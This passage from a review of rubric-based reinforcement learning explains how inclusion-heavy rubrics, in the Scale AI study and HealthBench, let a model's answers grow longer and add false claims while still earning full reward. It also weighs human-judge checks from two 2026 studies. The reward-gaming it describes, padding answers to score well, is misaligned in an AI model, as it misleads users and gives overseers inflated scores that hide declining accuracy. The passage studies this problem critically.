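The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. It is easy to list the facts an answer should contain but much harder to list every way it could mislead. The bicarbonate rubric has the same weakness, since an answer that met all five criteria but added three false statements would still get the full reward. As training went on, the model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

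HealthBench's rubrics also put about 76% of their weight on criteria that reward inclusion, so a rising HealthBench score can hide the same decline. More penalties for bad content might help, but they have to be well chosen. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics, the HealthBench score didn't change.

The Scale AI study doesn't prove that the rubrics' emphasis on inclusion caused the decline, because the researchers did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance. The frontier models agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as human graders agree with each other, but there is no such check of the models' overall preferences. Each setting also had only one training run.

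### Checks by human readers

Most of these gains were measured by model judges, but two studies also had people compare the answers. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) included a human comparison of answers to 100 science questions, with labels that hid which model had written each answer. On 72 questions, the human judge preferred the answer from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after rubric-based training, and on 6 the answer from the untrained base model. The rest were tied or unsure. On the 72 questions where both the human judge and GPT-4o, the rubric judge, had a preference, they agreed 69 times.

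This is clear evidence that people could see an improvement. But the starting model had only been pretrained, so almost any training that taught it to answer questions properly might have produced a large lead. The Scale AI researchers started from a model that could already do this, which may be why their results look so much worse. The human evaluators also saw the reference answer and the rubric's headings, which would have drawn their attention to the qualities that training had rewarded.

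*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a harder test, in which three people with research experience compared long research reports by a new system and DR Tulu, each with 8 billion parameters. The new system won 12 of the 30 comparisons, tied 10 and lost 8. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time. The new system did somewhat better on factual support, winning 15 and losing 7. DR Tulu had also been trained with rubrics, so even a decisive win would have shown only that one set of rubrics worked better than another.
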